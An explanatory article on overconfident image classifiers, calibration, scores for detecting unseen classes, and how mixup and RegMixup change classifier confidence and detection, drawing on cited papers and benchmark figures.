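# Mixup, RegMixup and the detection of unseen classes

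## What is an overconfident classifier, and how is detection of unseen classes measured?

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as ten kinds of animal and vehicle or a thousand kinds of object. It also gives each answer a confidence, which is a number between 0 and 1. Engineers want the confidence to match how often the answers are right, and to drop when a picture shows something that is not on the list, so that a person or another system can step in. A classifier is overconfident when its confidence is higher than its accuracy. Many classifiers are overconfident after ordinary training, and many also give high confidence to pictures of classes they were not trained on.

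Mixup is a training method that blends pairs of images and their labels, and it lowers the classifier's confidence. RegMixup, a later variant, adds the blended examples to ordinary training instead of replacing it. Lower confidence does not necessarily make a classifier better at detecting unseen classes, because detection depends only on how the scores rank the inputs, not on how high the scores are.

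### How training pushes confidence up

The last layer of a classifier with $K$ classes produces $K$ raw numbers, $z_1, \dots, z_K$, one for each class. These are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax converts logits of 4, 2 and 0 into probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Doubling all three logits raises the top probability to 0.982 without changing the order of the classes. Adding the same constant to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

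Training compares these probabilities with a target. In the ordinary set-up the target is one-hot, meaning 1 for the right class and 0 for every other. The cross-entropy loss is $-\sum_c t_c \log p_c$, where $t_c$ is the target for class $c$, and with a one-hot target it shrinks to $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the right class. If the first class is the right one in the example above, the loss is 0.143 before the doubling and 0.018 after it. It reaches zero only at a probability of exactly 1, which no finite logits can produce. (Mixup and label smoothing, which mixes a small uniform share into every target, use soft targets, for which a probability of 1 is no longer the best answer.)

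A network that already classifies every training picture correctly can still lower its loss by making its logits larger. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, show this by splitting the logit vector into a length and a direction. Increasing the length never changes the predicted class and never lowers the confidence in it, so gradient descent keeps increasing the length on correctly classified examples.

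For a simple case there is a theorem. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied a linear classifier whose training data a flat boundary can divide without error. The loss then has no minimum at any finite set of weights. After $t$ steps of gradient descent the weight vector is

$$w(t) = \hat{w}\log t + \rho(t)$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the separator that leaves the widest margin between the two classes and $\rho(t)$ is a remainder that grows far more slowly, if at all. The direction settles while the length grows for ever. The growth is slow: going from a thousand steps to a million roughly doubles the length, while the loss falls about a thousandfold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, restates the result as a distinction between scale and direction. The theorem carries over to several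 classes, and to one layer of a deep network under restrictive assumptions. It does not cover training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that many recipes include and that stops the runaway at some finite length.

Deep networks behave in much the same way. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) followed a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, its cross-entropy on test pictures got worse while its test error fell from 29% to 27%. Its probabilities became badly inflated as its accuracy improved, so stopping training earlier would have given up some accuracy. They also found that networks trained with less weight decay were more overconfident, as expected from the theory.

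Wei and colleagues also tracked the average length of the logit vector while training a network on CIFAR-10, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100. The length grew both for CIFAR-10 images and for photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data.

### Pictures that belong to no known class

Softmax probabilities add up to 1, and ordinary classifiers have no output for "none of these". A network that recognises the ten handwritten digits must therefore divide all of its probability among them even when the picture shows a shoe, so at least one digit gets 0.1 or more. The closest such a network can come to "none of these" is an even split, which gives each of the $K$ classes a probability of $1/K$.

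Real networks often assign probabilities that are far from an even split across the classes. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network that classifies handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU networks, the most common kind, become overconfident on almost any input scaled far enough from the origin. A ReLU network consists of linear steps and units that replace negative numbers with zero, so it divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear on each. If an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually stays in one region, where each logit changes linearly with distance. Unless two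 classes share exactly the same slope, the gap between the top logit and the rest then grows without limit, and confidence tends to 1. Dividing the logits by a constant afterwards does not prevent this, because the gap still grows without limit.

How much this matters for photographs is less clear, because pixel values are bounded and a photograph cannot be scaled up indefinitely. Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly apply to images. They also show that networks of radial basis functions, whose outputs fade with distance from stored training points, avoid the problem because their predictions approach an even split between the classes far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class to the network and proves that confidence in the original classes cannot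 then become arbitrarily high far from the training data.

### Entropy, calibration and temperature

Confidence looks only at the top class. Predictive entropy takes in all of them:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{c=1}^{K} p_c \log p_c$$

The entropy of the predicted probabilities is 0 when one class has all the probability and $\log K$ when all $K$ classes have equal probability. The probabilities 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 have an entropy of 0.44, against a maximum of 1.10 for three classes. Doubling the logits lowers the entropy to 0.09.

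Calibration is about whether the probabilities are true to their face value. If a classifier is calibrated and makes 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, about 80 of them are correct. The usual measure of the shortfall is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts $n$ test predictions by confidence into $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions there, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

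$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Using 15 bins, Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 16.5% on CIFAR-100 and 4.6% on CIFAR-10 for their 110-layer network. That network is old now, but *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) still describes modern deep classifiers as often overconfident.

The standard fix is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a single number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. One chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled examples not used in training. This simple method works well. On CIFAR-100, it reduced the ECE of Guo's network from 16.5% to 1.3%.

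Mattei and Loureiro proved that entropy increases with the temperature. Changing the temperature does not reorder the classes for any input, so accuracy stays the same. Their analysis also shows that if the classifier makes no mistakes on the held-out examples, the loss keeps falling as $T$ goes to zero. Fitting the temperature then pushes confidence toward 1 instead of lowering it, similar to the runaway in training.

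Both ECE and temperature scaling use labelled pictures of the known classes. A picture of anything else has no correct label among those classes to compare the classifier's answer with. So a classifier can have an ECE near zero and still be 99% sure that a picture of a shoe shows the digit 7.

### New classes and new appearances

A test picture can differ from the training pictures in two ways. In covariate shift, the picture looks different but its class is one the classifier was trained on: a cat with camera noise, a blurred cat, a drawing of a cat. The right answer is still "cat", but the classifier usually gives it less often. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large comparison from 2019 in which both accuracy and calibration got worse under such shifts.

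When a picture's class is new, no answer on the classifier's list is right, and the only good response is to reject the picture. *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Xiong, Xu and Yao) and *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) use "out-of-distribution" (OOD) in this sense, for data that shares no classes with the training data. Inputs from the training distribution are in-distribution (ID). Tests need to distinguish new classes from changed pictures because a detector that rejected every blurred photograph would be good at spotting changed pictures, but it would throw away cats that the classifier might have recognised and could miss a sharp photograph of an animal that wasn't in the training data.

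To test detection of unseen classes, researchers train a classifier on one dataset and add images from another at test time. A common pair is CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which makes a hard test because the images look alike but the classes differ. SVHN, a dataset of Street View house numbers, is less similar to CIFAR-10. That pair is also a less pure test of new classes, because close-ups of digits look so different from photographs of animals and vehicles that a detector may be responding to the general appearance of the images.

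For classifiers trained on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes and more than a million training photographs, Krumpl and colleagues count the test sets NINCO and SSB-Hard as near-OOD, meaning close in content to the training classes. They count iNaturalist (photographs of nature), Textures and OpenImage-O as far-OOD. They also test on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, which they call extreme, and on synthetic images that imitate faults such as a failing sensor. Any of these tests would be invalid if the test classes overlapped with the training classes. Hein and colleagues, for example, removed classes resembling those of CIFAR-10 from their ImageNet test pictures.

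### Five detection scores

A post-hoc detector takes a trained classifier and computes one number $S(x)$ for each input $x$. If $S(x)$ is at or above a threshold, the detector accepts the input as ID; otherwise, it rejects the input as OOD. The scores below differ mainly in which part of the network they use. All are written so that a higher score means the input is more like the training data.

| Score | Formula | What it reads |
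|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability (MSP) | $\max_c p_c$ | The largest softmax probability |
| Negative entropy | $\sum_c p_c \log p_c$ | All softmax probabilities |
| Max-logit score (MLS) | $\max_c z_c$ | The largest logit |
| Energy score | $\log \sum_c e^{z_c}$ | All logits |
| k-nearest-neighbour score (KNN) | $-\lVert f - f_{(k)} \rVert_2$ | Features from the layer before the logits |

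Hendrycks and Gimpel used the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as their baseline. They also tried measuring how far the probabilities are from uniform, which is equivalent to using negative entropy, and got results close to those of MSP.

*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) proposed the largest logit as a better baseline for problems with many classes, after it beat MSP on ImageNet and on a large set of scene photographs. Liu, Owens and colleagues introduced the energy score in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020). They follow the physics convention that lower energy means a more stable state, so the score in the table is the negative of their energy.

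The KNN score comes from *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) and does not use the logits. Here $f$ is the list of features (the numbers that the last layer receives), rescaled to length 1, and $f_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest such list among the training examples.

The logarithm of MSP is exactly MLS minus the energy score. Raising all the logits by 5 raises MLS and the energy score by 5 but leaves MSP and entropy unchanged, so MSP and entropy don't reflect the overall level of the logits. That level can be informative. Liu and colleagues give an example in which a network's MSP was nearly equal for a CIFAR-10 picture (1.0) and a picture of a house number (0.99), but the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

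*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues, 2025) compares the scores by how they treat the logits other than the largest. If the largest logit is held fixed, raising the others makes an input more likely to be accepted as a known class under energy, less likely under MSP, and makes no difference under MLS. There is no general reason why one of these treatments should be right for every network.

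### AUROC and FPR95

Two numbers measure how well a score separates inputs of known classes from inputs of unseen classes. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen ID input scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD input, with a tie counted as half. It is 50% for random guessing and 100% for perfect separation, and it doesn't depend on a choice of threshold.

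FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better. AUROC and FPR95 usually improve together, but not always. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and SVHN as OOD data, Liu and colleagues found that switching from MSP to the energy score cut FPR95 from 48.5% to 35.6% but also lowered AUROC from 91.9% to 91.0%.

The score with the lowest FPR95 depends on the network, so the early advantage of MLS and energy over MSP does not hold for every classifier. Shijo and colleagues compared the three scores on ImageNet classifiers. On ResNet-50d, MSP accepted 77.8% of OOD inputs, MLS 80.3% and energy 86.1%. On MobileNetV3 the order was reversed, with MSP at 75.0%, MLS at 66.4% and energy at 64.3%.

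Neither number depends on how rare the unseen classes are in use. Suppose 100 of 100,000 pictures show something new, and a detector has an FPR95 of 10%, which would be very good by the standards above. It rejects 90 of those 100, but it also rejects 5% of the ordinary pictures, nearly 5,000 of them. About 98% of the pictures it rejects are therefore ordinary. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned of this weakness of AUROC when they introduced the measure for this task.

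### Calibration and ranking

Lower confidence doesn't always mean better detection, because AUROC depends only on how the confidences of ID and OOD pictures rank against each other. Suppose three ID pictures have confidences of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and two OOD pictures have 0.92 and 0.55. That makes six pairs of one ID and one OOD picture. The ID picture at 0.95 is above both OOD pictures, while those at 0.90 and 0.60 are each above only the one at 0.55. The ID picture has the higher confidence in four of the six pairs, so AUROC is 4/6, or about 67%.

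If every score is halved, the ID pictures have 0.475, 0.45 and 0.30, the OOD pictures have 0.46 and 0.275, and AUROC is still 4/6. FPR95 doesn't change either. With only three ID pictures, accepting 95% means accepting all three, so the threshold drops from 0.60 to 0.30, and one of the two OOD pictures is accepted both times. But calibration does change. If the original confidences were about right for the known classes, the halved ones are far too low. Any change that keeps the scores in the same order leaves AUROC and FPR95 as they were, but can alter calibration.

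A classifier can also be perfectly calibrated on known classes and still be no better than chance at detecting unseen ones. If it gives every input a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time on known classes, its ECE is zero. Its AUROC is 50%, because every pair of a known-class input and an unseen-class input is tied.

Early measurements showed this pattern. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit network was 91% confident on average about noise, but it still detected noise with an AUROC of 90% because it was even more confident about most real digits. On photographs of scenes, their CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 72% and an AUROC of 95%, while their CIFAR-100 network was less confident, at 56%, but detected the scenes less well, with an AUROC of 91%.

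Temperature scaling, however, divides the logits rather than the scores. This keeps the classes in order within each input but can change which of two inputs has the higher MSP. For example, a picture with logits 10, 6 and −10 has an MSP of 0.982, and one with logits 10, 5 and 5 has an MSP of 0.987. At a temperature of 2, their MSPs are 0.881 and 0.859, so the first picture ranks higher instead. Changing the temperature can therefore slightly raise or lower the AUROC of MSP. It cannot change the AUROC of MLS, because dividing every largest logit by the same number keeps them in the same order, or the AUROC of KNN, which does not use the logits.

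For detection to improve, scores have to fall more for unseen classes than for known ones, by enough to change how the inputs rank. Wei and colleagues achieved this in 2022 by keeping the length of the logit vector constant during training. In one of their examples, a classifier with ordinary training gave a confidence of 1.0 to both a CIFAR-10 picture and a house number from SVHN. With the new loss, the confidences were 0.66 and 0.14. Across all of SVHN, the FPR95 of MSP fell from 50.3% to 8.0%. But when they trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on photographs of places, the new loss lowered it only from 81.1% to 80.2%.

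## How does mixup soften a classifier's outputs?

Ordinary training keeps pushing a classifier's confidence up because its targets are one-hot. *mixup* (Zhang, Cisse and colleagues, 2017) proposed training a network on weighted averages of two images, with their labels averaged in the same proportions. When the images come from different classes, the best prediction is a split between those classes rather than certainty in one of them.

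### Blending two images and their labels

Each training step takes a batch of images and shuffles a copy of it, so that every image gets a random partner. The program then draws a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and computes

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

in which each $x$ stands for the pixel values of one image and each $y$ for its one-hot label. The network receives only the blended image $\tilde{x}$, and the loss is the cross-entropy between its prediction and $\tilde{y}$. The original code draws one $\lambda$ for the whole batch and a new one at the next step. Blending three or more images cost more computation and brought no further gain in early trials.

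When mixup blends a cat image with a dog image at $\lambda = 0.7$, every pixel is 70% cat and 30% dog, and the target is 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog. The loss is $-0.7\log p_{\text{cat}} - 0.3\log p_{\text{dog}}$. It is lowest when the two probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, where it equals the entropy of the target, 0.61 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A network that gave the cat 0.99 and the dog 0.01 would have a loss of 1.39. The loss is therefore lowest when the cat logit exceeds the dog logit by $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85, and widening the gap further raises the loss, whereas with a one-hot target a wider gap always lowers it.

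### How α sets the strength of the blending

Mixup draws $\lambda$ from the distribution $\text{Beta}(\alpha, \alpha)$, whose density on the interval from 0 to 1 is proportional to $\lambda^{\alpha-1}(1-\lambda)^{\alpha-1}$. At $\alpha = 1$, all values of $\lambda$ are equally likely. When $\alpha$ is below 1, most draws fall near 0 or 1, so one image dominates the blend, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0, mixup approaches ordinary training. When $\alpha$ is above 1, the draws cluster around 0.5.

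The figures below follow from the formula for the Beta distribution. The entropies are for pairs from different classes, whose maximum entropy is 0.69 nats.

| | α = 0.3 | α = 1 | α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws in which one image has over 90% of the weight | 57% | 20% | almost none |
| Draws with λ between 0.4 and 0.6 | 9% | 20% | 80% |
| Average weight of the heavier image | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
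| Average entropy of the target (nats) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

Two networks trained with mixup can have very different targets, depending on $\alpha$. Zhang and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$ on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and mixup cut the test error of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 25.6% to 21.1%. On ImageNet, values between 0.1 and 0.4 improved accuracy, while large values made the networks underfit. RegMixup uses values as high as 20.

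### Vicinal risk

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training examples, which statisticians call the empirical risk. This average doesn't measure the loss on inputs that lie between or around those examples. Vicinal risk minimisation, which Chapelle and colleagues proposed in 2000, replaces each example with artificial examples near it and minimises the average loss over those. One can make them by adding random noise to an image, flipping it or rotating it slightly, and keeping its label.

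In mixup the neighbours of an image lie on the straight lines that join it to the other training images, and the label changes along the line. The quantity to minimise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{i,j,\lambda}\bigl[\ell\bigl(\tilde{y}, f(\tilde{x})\bigr)\bigr]$$

where $f$ is the network, $\ell$ is the cross-entropy and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs of training images and all values of $\lambda$. The assumption behind this is that probabilities should change in a straight line from one image to the other. That is a modelling choice and not a fact about pictures, since nobody photographs an animal that is 70% cat. Zhang and colleagues defend it on grounds of simplicity, and they measured that networks trained this way have smaller gradients between training images.

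### Why ordinary photographs get softer answers too

Nobody blends the pictures at test time, so it isn't obvious that softer answers on blends should also mean softer answers on clean images. A very small model shows one way in which it happens. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) analyses mixup with a logistic classifier that has a single input $x$, which is either −1 or 1. Leaving out the intercept, which is zero here by symmetry, the probability of the positive class is

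$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-wx}}$$

Suppose that −1 always belongs to the negative class and 1 to the positive one. Ordinary training then increases the slope $w$ without limit. With mixup at $\alpha = 1$, half of the pairs combine identical inputs and keep their hard targets. The other half produce inputs between −1 and 1, where the target rises linearly from 0 to 1. Setting the gradient of the loss to zero gives $w \approx 3.54$ and a confidence of 0.97 on the clean inputs. This slope is a compromise, because the same $w$ has to fit both clean and blended inputs. A slope of 10 would fit the clean inputs better, but it would give a 0.7/0.3 blend a probability of 0.98 when its target is 0.7.

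The 2026 paper uses conflicting labels, with three quarters of the examples at 1 positive and one quarter of those at −1. Ordinary training stops at $w = \log 3$, where the probabilities match these frequencies and calibration is perfect. The paper proves that the gradient of the mixup loss still pushes the slope down at this point, which makes the model underconfident. The effect is tiny, however, as solving the example numerically gives a confidence of 0.748 instead of 0.750. Mixup has a large effect in this model only when ordinary training would increase the slope without limit.

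### Does the network only ever receive soft labels?

*RegMixup* (Pinto, Yang and colleagues, 2022) gives a simpler explanation. A random $\lambda$ is almost never exactly 0 or 1, so the network never trains on an unblended image and learns to predict smoothed labels for every input. This explanation is too strong if taken literally.

A blend of two cats has the target "cat" with probability 1, whatever $\lambda$ is. If the classes are equally common, one random pair in ten has a one-hot target on CIFAR-10, and one in a hundred on CIFAR-100. Many of the other blends are also close to clean when $\alpha$ is small. At $\alpha = 0.3$, the value Pinto and colleagues chose for mixup on both datasets, one image has more than 99% of the weight in 28% of draws. In 14% of draws it has more than 99.9%, so no pixel changes by more than about a quarter of a brightness step on the 0 to 255 scale, and the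 blend is practically a clean image with an almost one-hot target.

The argument also has a more basic problem. If the network could infer $\lambda$ perfectly from a blended image, its best prediction would be $\lambda$ for one class and $1-\lambda$ for the other. These values approach 1 and 0 as the second image fades out, so the best prediction on a clean image would still be one-hot. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion more formally by deriving a closed form for the classifier that minimises the mixup loss over a sufficiently rich class of functions. Under mild conditions, this classifier also minimises the ordinary empirical risk, which for one-hot labels means full confidence on the training images (assuming that no image appears under two labels). The paper also constructs a dataset on which the classifier does not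 minimise that risk.

Soft labels alone therefore don't explain soft outputs on clean images. The softness has to come from the network's limits, either because it cannot estimate $\lambda$ accurately or because it cannot change its outputs sharply enough near the clean images. For example, if a network cannot detect the second image until that image's share passes 10%, its best confidence below that point is the average weight of the heavier image. For pairs from different classes, this is about 0.98 at $\alpha = 0.3$ and 0.95 at $\alpha = 1$. Clean images get the same confidence because the network can't tell them apart from faint blends.

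Mixup does soften the outputs of real networks on clean images. Pinto and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of CIFAR-10 images from different classes and blended each pair in 20 proportions. A network trained with mixup had higher predictive entropy than an ordinary one at almost every proportion. Their explanation also fits better as $\alpha$ grows, because at $\alpha = 20$ training includes nothing close to a clean image. Even then, a network may recognise clean images well. Zhang and colleagues report that a network trained only on equal averages of two images still reaches a very low training error on the unmixed images in CIFAR-10, but that this error rises considerably on ImageNet.

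### Mixup as regularisation

A regulariser is anything in training that keeps a model from fitting its examples too closely, such as a penalty on large weights. Mixup has no explicit penalty, but several analyses rewrite its loss as the ordinary training loss plus a penalty.

Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020), in *On Mixup Regularization*, start by always naming the heavier image first, so that its weight, $\theta$, lies between 0.5 and 1. Let $\bar{\theta}$ be the average of $\theta$, and let $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ be the average training image and the average label. The mixup loss is then exactly the ordinary loss on the altered examples

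$$\tilde{x}_i = \bar{x} + \bar{\theta}(x_i - \bar{x}), \qquad \tilde{y}_i = \bar{y} + \bar{\theta}(y_i - \bar{y})$$

with random noise of mean zero added to both. (The tildes here stand for the altered examples before the noise, not for the blends.) Every image moves towards the average image, which lowers its contrast, and every label moves towards the average label. The change in the labels is label smoothing. With ten equally common classes and $\alpha = 1$, $\bar{\theta}$ is 0.75, so the smoothed target is 0.775 for the right class and 0.025 for each of the others. Carratino and colleagues prove that for linear models such smoothing raises the average entropy of the predictions.

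Unlike plain label smoothing, mixup pairs its soft labels with low-contrast images, whereas test photographs have full contrast. One proposed correction is to reduce the test image's contrast in the same way and divide the network's output by $\bar{\theta}$. When the classes are balanced, the division amounts to temperature scaling with a temperature below 1, which raises confidence. The two steps cancel out if the data are centred on zero and the network's output grows in proportion to its input, because full contrast then already enlarges the logits by the right amount.

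The correction helped when mixup had softened the outputs too much. On ImageNet with $\alpha = 0.5$, it lowered the ECE of a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, from 7.1% to 2.8%. With $\alpha = 0.25$, it raised the ECE slightly, from 2.4% to 2.9%. On artificially corrupted ImageNet pictures, it made calibration worse at both settings, probably because classifiers tend to be overconfident on such pictures and the extra softness had offset this.

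In *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020) expand the mixup loss around the clean training images. To second order, it equals the ordinary training loss plus terms that depend on the slope and curvature of the network's output in the directions of the other training images. The weight of the slope terms increases with $\alpha$. In a small test with a logistic model and a two-layer network, the approximate loss stayed close to the actual mixup loss.

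This expansion explains smoother outputs better than it explains the cap on confidence. For a two-class problem, its terms contain the factor $p - y$ or $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability and $y$ the label. Both factors approach zero as the network becomes certain and correct on its training images. The actual mixup loss, however, increases as the network becomes certain about a 0.7/0.3 blend. The analysis by Carratino and colleagues keeps the smoothed labels in its main term and does not have this gap.

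Neither analysis implies that blending always changes a model. Carratino and colleagues show that with a linear model and squared error in place of cross-entropy, mixup returns the ordinary least-squares solution, because the straight line that best fits the original points also best fits their averages.

### When softer means better calibrated

Lower confidence improves calibration only if the confidence was too high. *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2021) formalised this for two classes whose examples follow spherical normal distributions centred on $\theta^*$ and $-\theta^*$. With labels $y_i$ of 1 and −1, the classifier estimates $\theta^*$ as $\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i y_i$, and its logits are proportional to $\hat{\theta}^\top x$.

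If both classes are equally common in the training data, averaging over all the blends gives

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{mix}} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\lambda^2 + (1-\lambda)^2\bigr]\,\hat{\theta} = \frac{\alpha+1}{2\alpha+1}\,\hat{\theta}$$

At $\alpha = 1$, mixup scales the estimate by 2/3 without changing its direction, which has the same effect as a temperature of 1.5. In this model, it lowers every confidence but does not change the ranking of the inputs by confidence.

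According to the theorem, mixup with a suitable Beta distribution lowers the calibration error when the number of parameters is comparable to the number of examples. In this case, sampling noise makes $\hat{\theta}$ too long, and mixup corrects the error by shortening it. When there are far fewer parameters than examples, the estimate is already accurate, so shortening it produces underconfidence and makes calibration worse. In experiments with fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, mixup lowered the ECE more for wider and deeper networks, which is consistent with the theorem.

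Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, made the first broad measurements of mixup's calibration, and also reported better detection of unseen classes. Mixup improved calibration on several image datasets, including ImageNet, and on three text datasets, where they blended the numerical representations of the words. The choice of $\alpha$ turned out to matter a great deal. These are their results for an 18-layer network:

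| Training | ECE on CIFAR-10 | ECE on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.3% | 4.9% |
| Mixup, α = 0.4 (CIFAR-10) or 0.5 (CIFAR-100) | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| Mixup, α = 1 | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 8.9% | 6.6% |

The gains at smaller values of $\alpha$ were modest, and ECE was lowest for values between 0.2 and 0.4. Overconfidence kept falling as $\alpha$ rose, but at $\alpha = 1$, the setting of the original CIFAR experiments, calibration was much worse than after ordinary training because the network had become underconfident. Longer training did not bring the overconfidence back. After 1,000 passes through the data, the training loss was close to zero for ordinary networks but still well above zero for mixup networks, whose ECE showed no upward trend.

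Mixup produces a practically endless supply of new images, so its calibration benefit might have come from the extra variety and not from the blended labels. To test this, Thulasidasan and colleagues blended the images as before but gave each blend the hard label of the heavier image. The calibration benefit disappeared. This is good evidence that the blended labels matter, although the comparison is a little unfair to the blended images, because labeling a 55/45 blend simply "cat" itself teaches the classifier to be overconfident. In the original mixup paper, Zhang and colleagues ran a matching test of accuracy on CIFAR-10. Blending only the images lowered the error from 5.5% to 5.2%, and blending the labels as well lowered it to 4.2%.

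Underconfidence becomes more likely when mixup is combined with other methods that lower confidence. An ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks, so its top probability cannot exceed the average of its members' top probabilities. If mixup has already made each member underconfident, averaging tends to make the underconfidence worse. Pinto and colleagues cite "Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration" (Wen and colleagues, 2021) for the observation that mixup lowers confidence.

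Later tests support both parts of the 2019 result. *Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration* (2025) again found that confidence falls rapidly as $\alpha$ grows, until the classifier is underconfident. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) tested mixup on CIFAR-100 together with distillation, in which a small network learns to copy the probabilities of a larger one. Mixup lowered the small network's ECE at every softness of the larger network's probabilities. But with mixup, softening those probabilities further lowered both ECE and accuracy.

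### The temperatures fitted to mixup networks

A fitted temperature above 1 means that the network was overconfident, and one below 1 that it was underconfident. Pinto and colleagues chose the $T$ that gave the lowest ECE on held-out images, with these results for WideResNet-28-10 (a 28-layer network with wide layers) and ResNet-50:

| Training | CIFAR-10, WideResNet | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100, WideResNet | CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
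|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.32 | 1.51 | 1.33 | 1.42 | 1.19 |
| Mixup | 0.73 | 0.82 | 1.09 | 1.21 | 1.06 |
| RegMixup | 1.12 | 1.31 | 1.23 | 1.21 | 1.14 |

Mixup lowered the fitted temperature in all five cases, but it made the networks underconfident only on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet they were still somewhat overconfident. Correcting underconfidence takes a temperature below 1; a temperature of 0.73, for example, raises a two-class probability of 0.90 to 0.95. The mixup setting was $\alpha = 0.3$ on both CIFAR datasets, so it does not explain the difference between them. Accuracy is a likely reason. The WideResNet trained with mixup classified 97% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly and 83% of CIFAR-100 test images, so an average confidence of 0.90 would be too low on the first dataset and too high on the second.

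In the same experiments, temperature scaling did not remove the difference in calibration between mixup and ordinary training. After scaling, Pinto and colleagues measured calibration error with adaptive ECE, a version of ECE whose bins hold equal numbers of predictions. Mixup had the lower error in three of the five cases. On CIFAR-100, the WideResNet's error was 2.0% with mixup and 3.8% with ordinary training, while ResNet-50's was 7.5% with mixup and 2.9% with ordinary training.

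The 7.5% may reflect that particular training run more than mixup itself. *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025), which takes some of its figures from a 2023 study, also lists a ResNet-50 trained with mixup on CIFAR-100. That model's adaptive ECE fell from 8.7% to 2.2% with temperature scaling.

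## Does mixup alone help to detect unseen classes?

The calibration results don't settle whether mixup helps detection, because a network can be well calibrated on the known classes and still fail to separate them from new ones. Two early papers used nearly the same α but reported opposite effects. Thulasidasan and colleagues reported in 2019 that mixup improved detection, and Pinto and colleagues reported in 2022 that it made detection worse. Most of the other evidence supports the later paper, at least when the detection score comes from the logits or the softmax probabilities.

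### A gain on STL-10 in 2019

Thulasidasan and colleagues trained VGG-16, a 16-layer network, on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. They then showed it pictures from ImageNet classes that were absent from the training data, and images of random noise with the same mean and variance as the training images. They compared mixup at α = 0.4 with ordinary training, with temperature scaling, and with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs each image through the network several times with random units switched off and averages the predictions. These are the AUROC values:

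| Method | Unseen ImageNet classes | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.57 | 73.28 |
| Mixup | 83.28 | 95.93 |
| Temperature scaling | 56.2 | 54.2 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 78.93 | 70.57 |

Mixup gained 22.7 points on noise but only 2.7 on unseen classes. Another of their experiments suggests why noise was so much easier. They added increasingly strong random perturbations to the images and measured the networks' confidence. The ordinary network's confidence fell at first but rose again far from the training data, as the theorem by Hein and colleagues would suggest. The mixup network's confidence declined gradually, together with its accuracy. The theorem applies to this network too, since it is also a ReLU network, but perhaps only further from the data. Mixup seems to have reduced ordinary networks' overconfidence far from the training data, which is useful, but this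 may help less with unseen classes because a photograph of an unfamiliar animal has little in common with noise.

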